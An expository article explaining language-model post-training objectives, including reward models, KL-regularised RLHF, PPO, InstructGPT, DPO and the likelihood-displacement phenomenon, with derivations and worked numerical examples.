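# DPO, GRPO and related training objectives for language models: what each optimises and why there are so many variants

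## What are these training objectives trying to achieve?

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Given a question about the capital of France, it may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert (2026) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to explain why further training is necessary. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Much of it adjusts the model so that its responses score better by some measure. The training objective is the formula that defines what counts as better and how to weigh improvement against its drawbacks.

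The best-known objectives for this stage are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which a Stanford group published in 2023, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Both grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure in which a model generates responses, a second model scores them as a stand-in for human judgement, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Most of the terms in DPO and GRPO make sense only as changes to RLHF.

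### The probability of a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of these, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

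Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and $\theta$ is its adjustable weights. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is their product, 0.1, and its log-probability is −2.3, using natural logarithms. Adding a token cannot raise the log-probability. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-probability of about −45. Long responses therefore have low log-probabilities almost regardless of their quality, which matters for several variants of DPO.

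Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest use of this quantity. Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and adjust the weights to maximise the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over them. Pretraining uses the same formula. The main difference, as Lambert notes, is that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write responses but not to predict what users ask.

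But a model that learns to imitate the full range of human text also learns the errors in it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Demonstrations show the model what to say, but they don't directly show which of its other likely responses are worse, or by how much.

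### Preference pairs and verifiable rewards

Two kinds of feedback supply that information. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one that a judge chose and one the judge rejected. Pairs suit qualities such as helpfulness or tone, where nobody can write down a rule for a good response but most people can compare two. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes, such as 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, or 1 if code passes its unit tests. It needs no model of human judgement, but it is available only where somebody can write the check.

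Many pipelines use both preference data and verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, the research institute Ai2 trained Tülu 3, whose recipe is openly documented, on about a million instruction examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally on roughly 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards.

A verifiable reward is already a number. A preference pair is only a comparison, and the standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

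$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

If two responses have equal scores, each wins half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and fit it by maximum likelihood. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

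$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. If the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the chosen response behind by 1, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient is almost three times as large, so the fit concentrates on pairs that the network has in the wrong order.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference. Rafailov and colleagues prove this, and also that such a shift does not change which policy is best under the objective described below. DPO's derivation depends on both facts.

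The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that people's preferences fit a single scale of scores, so it cannot represent a cycle in which judges mostly choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Research on choosing from comparisons without an underlying score has instead looked for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. That seems about right, since people use it more because it is convenient and gets results than because of evidence that human preferences have this form.

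### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

Given a reward, the obvious goal is to make its expected value as large as possible. With a learned reward model this goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was fitted on, and a policy under enough pressure will find strange text that scores highly. Standard RLHF therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before this training stage. For a given prompt, the objective is

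$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

and training averages it over prompts. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Besides protecting against errors in the reward model, Rafailov and colleagues point out, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring response.

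This problem has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive. Put both terms inside one expectation and factor out $-\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is not a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum makes it one:

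$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. This result is older than its use in DPO, and *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits it to Peters and Schaal in 2007 and to Go and colleagues in 2023.

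A small case shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and only three responses are possible. The reference model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, "Canberra" 0.3, and "Canberra, though many people guess Sydney" 0.1. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The formula gives these optimal policies:

| $\beta$ | "Sydney" (reward 0) | "Canberra" (reward 1) | "Canberra, though…" (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from reference |
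|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | <0.01 | <0.01 | >0.99 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At $\beta = 5$ the policy stays close to the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives nearly all its probability to the top-scoring response, leaving little variety. In the row for $\beta = 1$, the most likely response is the plain "Canberra", even though another response scores higher, because the reference model gave that other response a low probability. The objective balances the reward against closeness to the reference model, and a response to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero however high its reward.

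With a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the relative probabilities among correct responses unchanged. Lambert reports in his November 2026 edition that many developers who train on verifiable rewards drop the KL penalty. One reason for the penalty is weaker with these rewards, because a check on a final answer does not lose accuracy on unfamiliar text the way a reward model does. Without the penalty, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, and the formula no longer picks out a single one.

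### Policy gradients and baselines

Knowing the formula for the best policy is not enough to produce a model that follows it, because the sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum in small steps, using only responses that the policy itself generates.

Write $R(y)$ for the quantity to maximise. The difficulty is that the weights $\theta$ affect which responses appear, and sampling is not an operation one can differentiate. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ gets round this:

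$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \, R(y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it from a sample. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, does this by generating some responses, scoring them, and raising the log-probability of each in proportion to its score.

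Policy gradient estimates from sampled responses are noisy. Suppose a policy gives two responses equal probability, with rewards 10 and 11, and has a single weight that raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the other. The true gradient is 0.25. An estimate from one sampled response is either $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ or $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$. These average to 0.25, but each is at least 20 times too large in magnitude, and the second has the wrong sign.

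The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a value that does not depend on the sampled response. The subtraction leaves the average unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the derivative of their sum is zero. With $b = 10.5$ in the example, the two possible estimates become $0.5 \times 0.5$ and $(-0.5) \times (-0.5)$. Both equal 0.25, so there is no noise left. In real problems, a good baseline reduces the noise but usually doesn't remove it. The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, meaning how much better a response was than expected, and GRPO differs from its predecessors mainly in how it computes the baseline. When $R$ includes the KL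 penalty term $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, it depends on $\theta$ itself, but the extra gradient this creates also averages to zero, by the same identity.

### Proximal policy optimization

Generating responses is slow, and REINFORCE in its plain form uses each batch for one update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, makes several updates per batch safe enough to be practical. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, so PPO weights each token by an importance ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it:

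$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

With $A_t$ as the estimated advantage of token $t$, the quantity that PPO maximises is the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t, \;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2.

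Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy generated it, and its advantage is +2. At the start $\rho = 1$ and the term equals 2. If an update raises the token's probability to 0.22, $\rho$ becomes 1.1, which is inside the clipping range, so the term is 2.2 and its gradient still acts to raise the probability. If a later update raises the probability to 0.30, $\rho$ becomes 1.5, the unclipped product is 3.0 and the clipped one is $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$. The term takes the smaller value, 2.4, which is the same for every probability above 0.24, so the gradient is zero and the token no longer contributes to the update.

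The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose the same token has an advantage of −2, but its probability still rises to 0.30, which can happen because all tokens share the same weights. The minimum of the two products, −3.0 and −2.4, is the unclipped −3.0, so the full gradient remains to push the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move a probability further in the right direction once it is out of range, but does not affect corrections. It does not strictly limit how far the probability can move, because updates for other tokens can still push it out of range.

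The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues ran each version of the objective on every task with three random seeds, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. The version with neither scored −0.39, an average made negative by a very low score on one task. On these tasks, the results strongly support limiting how far each update moves the policy, but they are weaker evidence for clipping over a penalty. The policies were also networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which are very different from a pretrained language model.

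Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep a policy close to an earlier version of itself. Clipping compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, so the policy can stay within the clipping range at every step and still end up far from where it started. The KL penalty discourages this drift by comparing the policy with the reference model throughout the run.

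The advantages come from a critic, a second trained network that predicts the reward still to come from each point in a response. Developers train it by squared error against the rewards that the policy then receives. If the critic predicts 0.5 before a token and 0.8 after it, with no reward in between, the token looks 0.3 better than expected. This one-step difference is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V$ is the critic's prediction, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards that language-model training usually sets to 1. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced generalised advantage estimation, which adds up these differences from token $t$ onwards with shrinking weights: $A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1}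 + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$. With $\lambda = 1$ the sum reduces to the actual later reward minus the critic's prediction, which is noisy but introduces no bias even if the critic is poor. With $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, which is far less noisy but wrong wherever the critic is wrong. Values in between trade noise against bias.

Training a language model with PPO takes a lot of memory and computation. PPO keeps four networks in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic) and trains two of them, the policy and the critic. DPO needs neither a reward model nor a critic, and GRPO replaces the critic with the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

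### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which combined these pieces in the form that later work built on. OpenAI started with GPT-3 models of 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, and about 40 contractors supplied the judgements.

The team first did supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because pairs from the same ranking are so similar. Keeping every pair from a prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even for the largest policy, because training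 a reward model with 175 billion was unstable.

The last step of InstructGPT's training was PPO on about 31,000 further prompts. The policy wrote one response per prompt, the reward model scored it, and each token received a KL penalty relative to the fine-tuned model, with $\beta = 0.02$. The critic started as a copy of the reward model. Each round generated 512 responses and split them into eight portions for eight successive updates, with $\epsilon = 0.2$. The full run took about 500 rounds and generated 256,000 responses. The importance ratio was exactly 1 for the first portion of every round and clipping could take effect only on the other seven, so training was much closer to plain policy gradient than one might expect from PPO's formula.

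Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and even preferred the 1.3-billion version to the largest GPT-3. Those figures reflect the whole training pipeline. For the reinforcement learning stage, the better comparison is with the largest model that had only supervised fine-tuning, which InstructGPT beat about 73% of the time. That is still a large gain, though disagreement among labelers limits it, since they agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues say the model moved towards the stated preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers, which they distinguish from human values in general.

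PPO also lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team tried to prevent this with a stronger KL penalty on the smallest model, using pretrained GPT-3 as the reference. Even at $\beta = 2$, a hundred times the usual value, the drops in reading scores remained, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked much better, and the released models were trained this way. So a small KL divergence from the reference model, measured on the training prompts, does not guarantee that the model keeps its abilities on other tasks.

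### Three meanings of "objective"

The InstructGPT pipeline also shows why the word "objective" is confusing in this literature. It can mean a goal, a surrogate loss, or a gradient estimator, and papers switch between these meanings without saying so.

The goal of training here is a policy with a high expected reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Nobody can compute this value exactly, because it averages over every possible response.

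The surrogate loss is the formula a programmer writes for software to differentiate, such as PPO's clipped expression. Its value need not track the goal. When every ratio is 1 and the advantages in a batch average zero, the clipped expression equals zero however good or bad the policy is, and only its gradient is informative. Different surrogates can also have the same gradient, as $A_t \log \pi_\theta$ and $\rho_t A_t$ do when the current policy matches the one that generated the samples.

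The estimator is the calculation that turns a finite batch of responses into an approximate gradient. It depends on the choice of baseline, the critic, the value of $\lambda$ and the number of responses per prompt. Changing the estimator may affect only the noise in the gradient and leave the goal unchanged, as adding a baseline does. It may also introduce bias, as a poor critic does when $\lambda$ is below 1.

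DPO keeps the goal of RLHF but replaces the surrogate with a classification loss on preference pairs. GRPO keeps most of PPO's surrogate but replaces the advantage estimator. The goal, surrogate and estimator are not always cleanly separated, and disputes about variants often begin where they overlap. For example, many implementations of PPO divide a response's summed token losses by the number of tokens in the response. Lambert notes that this division comes from common practice, not from the formal derivation. It changes how much a long response counts relative to a short one, and so changes what the policy learns to do.

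## What does DPO optimise?

DPO trains a policy on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no text generation during training. To do this, it reverses the formula for the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. The formula gives the optimal policy for a given reward, so reversing it gives a reward for which a given policy would be optimal.

### From the optimal policy to the loss

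The optimal policy is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Because of $Z(x)$, nobody can compute this reward for a single response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

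$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

We can check this with the question about Australia's capital. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raised the probability of plain "Canberra" from 0.300 to 0.379 and that of the longer answer from 0.100 to 0.343. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.23 and 1.23, which differ by exactly 1, as the two rewards did.

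The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and leave out the term that cancels. What remains is the implicit reward of a response:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO uses it as the score in the loss for a reward model, and so fits the policy by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

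The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this way of writing rewards is fully general. If the reference model gives every response some probability, every reward function has exactly one implicit reward that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

DPO requires only four log-probabilities for each pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half, according to Lambert's *Lecture 6*.

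The DPO loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict which response a judge chose. The goal of RLHF is defined by an expected reward and a KL penalty, which are connected to the loss only through its derivation and do not appear in it. The coefficient $\beta$, which set the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, now scales the margin. Whether minimising this loss also achieves the goal of RLHF depends on conditions that real training only partly meets.

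### The gradient and its weight

Write $m$ for the margin. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, whose slope is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model's terms are constants and vanish on differentiation, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

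The gradient from each pair pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the push. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0, every weight is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The weight falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3 and rises to 0.95 at a margin of −3. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute little, but their weight never reaches 0, so a wider margin always lowers the loss further.

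"Ranks correctly" here refers to the implicit rewards, which measure change from the reference model. Every pair therefore starts with the same weight of 0.5, whether the reference model already makes the chosen response a thousand times more likely than the rejected one or favours the rejected one.

The weight seems to matter in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model without the weight, raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. On the summarisation task, it produced strings of one repeated word.

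### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023. Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in open-source code. Other methods of the period also avoided reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, SLiC-HF. One term of its loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability above the rejected one's by a fixed amount, without using a reference model.

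The first of the three DPO experiments came closest to testing the derivation. The task was for the policy, GPT-2 large, to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. For each of 25,000 openings, the team sampled four continuations from the fine-tuned model, formed all six pairs, and used the classifier to label the winner of each pair. Because they had the true reward, they could measure both parts of the RLHF objective, average reward and KL divergence, which they recorded every 100 steps in 22 training runs across several methods and settings. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

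That last comparison is more informative about PPO than about the objective. A perfect optimiser with the true reward would find the best possible trade-off, so DPO could win only because those PPO runs did not find it. The setting also favoured DPO, since the pairs came from the reference model itself and the texts were simple.

For summarisation, the team trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the generated text is). PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's at high temperatures. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

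Human raters who directly compared the two methods' summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With a sample of 272, the margin of error is at least 6 points. When GPT-4 was the judge, DPO's summaries won 54% of the time with one prompt and 47% with another, so which method won more often depended on the prompt's wording.

The dialogue experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia and 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in two responses, one marked as preferred. Of the methods that need little compute, only DPO produced responses that beat the preferred ones in the dataset. It roughly matched sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes much more compute. The experiment gave no useful comparison with PPO, because the publicly available PPO model did no better than the base model.

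These results were good evidence that DPO was a practical substitute for PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence that the two would produce the same policy. According to Lambert, other researchers didn't find data and settings that worked well until the autumn of 2023, after which models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 made DPO popular.

### Likelihood displacement

One surprise from wider use was that the probability of the chosen responses often falls during training. An example with $\beta = 0.1$ shows how the loss allows this:

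| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, after training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −41 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Rejected response | −38 | −45 | −7 | −0.7 |

The margin is $-0.1 - (-0.7) = 0.6$, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to $-\log \sigma(0.6) \approx 0.437$, even though the chosen response is now only 37% as likely as before. A policy that raised the chosen response's log-probability to −34 and left the rejected one's at −38 would have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the margin, which would still be 0.6.

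These two responses initially had a combined probability of less than $10^{-16}$, so the loss of either one matters little in itself. It matters more which other responses become more likely as a side effect. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied where the probability goes. They call displacement benign when the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

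Their simplest experiment trained three models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one prompt at a time with one-word responses. In every setting they report, the probability of the chosen word fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained with "No" as the chosen response and "Never" as the rejected one, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement therefore doesn't require long responses or conflicting examples.

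This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. Its last layer holds one vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with a hidden vector that summarises the text so far. DPO's gradient moves the hidden vector along the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected one's. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, which measures how negative a word is, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is 2 − 3 = −1, so the hidden vector moves in the negative direction. A move of −1 changes the score of "No" by −2, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +2. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", which lowers the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

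Razin and colleagues' analysis extends this to longer responses. It treats the hidden vectors as if training could set them freely, and predicts more displacement when a model represents the chosen and rejected responses similarly. To compute their measure of this similarity, the CHES score, they add up the hidden vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs, with scores ranging from the lowest to the highest in a standard dataset. The chosen responses' log-probability rose on the lowest-scoring sets, and higher-scoring sets always produced larger falls. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which had earlier been suggested as the cause, did not predict displacement.

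In the most worrying experiment, the team used DPO to try to make two models that already refused many unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and the preference pairs favoured refusals over compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and in those cases a reward model picked the winner. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result, because the training data included nothing meant to preserve helpfulness.

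Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also lowered refusal rates. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, and so did adding a supervised fine-tuning term that directly raises the chosen response's probability. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the added term did, but it discarded most of the data, and the benefit disappeared when the team kept more than 15% of the pairs. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement is probably benign in many ordinary uses.

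### Later work on causes and remedies

Some displacement is optimal under the RLHF objective. In the example of Australia's capital, with $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy lowers the probability of plain "Canberra" from 0.30 to 0.27, even though "Canberra" beats "Sydney", because the longer answer scores higher still and gains probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument that if a dataset contains only mediocre responses, a good policy should move away from all of them and towards better ones outside the data. Whether it finds the better ones depends on how the network generalises, and the paper shows that without helpful generalisation DPO can raise the probability of bad responses instead. This argument is compatible with the refusal experiment, since the same loss permits shifts towards either better or worse responses.

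Displacement is more dangerous when few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to several earlier findings that DPO tends to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning. When a correct solution loses probability, an incorrect one is likely to gain it, because most possible solutions are wrong.

Other explanations of displacement involve more than the similarity of the two responses. *Suan* (2026) attributes it to the form of the gradient shared by most losses of this type. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the implicit reward, which does not account for responses missing from the dataset. These accounts overlap with that of Razin and colleagues more than they conflict with it. The loss does not fix the overall level of the two probabilities, and the network's representations determine whether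 they rise or fall.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) traces displacement to the choice of KL divergence. Other divergences can replace it, each defined by a function $f$ of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The paper proves that avoiding displacement requires an $f$ whose minimum is at a ratio of 1 or more. For KL divergence, $f(t) = t \log t$ has its minimum at $1/e$, or about 0.37, so DPO does not meet this condition. The paper does not show that meeting the condition is enough to prevent displacement, but a loss designed to meet it reduced displacement in experiments that mostly used one model and one dataset.

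The chosen response's implicit reward can fall during part of training without displacement. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, reports that under DPO this reward rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the rejected response's reward fell to −25. Since the implicit reward starts at zero, +2 means that the chosen responses were still more likely than before training. Nearly all of the margin came from making rejected responses less likely.

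Researchers also disagree about whether to discard the pairs that cause trouble. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and changing how training uses them. On Llama-3-8B, its method outperformed two losses that add a term to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. That comparison used general preference data, while the evidence for filtering came from refusal data, so neither result establishes which remedy to use on other kinds of data.

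### When DPO and reward-model training share an optimum

The claim that DPO optimises for the same goal as RLHF depends on assumptions that play different roles in the derivation. The usual list is a correct preference model, data that cover the possible responses, and exact optimisation.

The first is not required for equivalence. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that the two methods share an optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, provided that some finite reward fits the data best. This is because the Bradley–Terry loss of any reward equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for it, so the best reward corresponds to the best policy. If the preference model is wrong, both methods are therefore wrong in the same way. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each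 80% of the time, and the dataset contains equal numbers of each comparison. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the shared optimum is the reference model.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute the equivalence on other grounds, arguing that it holds only if the reference model does not favour the rejected response too strongly. In the earlier example, the reference model's log-probabilities differ by 2 in favour of the rejected response. With $\beta = 0.1$, their condition requires a true reward difference of more than 0.2, which corresponds to judges choosing the better response more than 55% of the time. Below that level, the RLHF optimum leaves the rejected response more likely. But if the labels occur at their true frequencies, DPO's loss is lowest at that same policy. The condition therefore identifies when the shared optimum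 ranks a pair differently from human judges, but it does not show a difference between the two methods. Yang and colleagues find a difference by comparing RLHF on the true reward with DPO on data in which each pair has one fixed winner.

DPO and RLHF differ when the preference data don't cover every possible response. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the data compare only A with B. A policy with probabilities 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, because the ratio of A to B is 2 in both. DPO therefore has no term that would prevent the policy from giving 97% of its probability to C, which no judge has seen. RLHF would penalise the second policy more, because it estimates its KL penalty from the policy's own responses. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.04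 for the first policy and 0.94 for the second.

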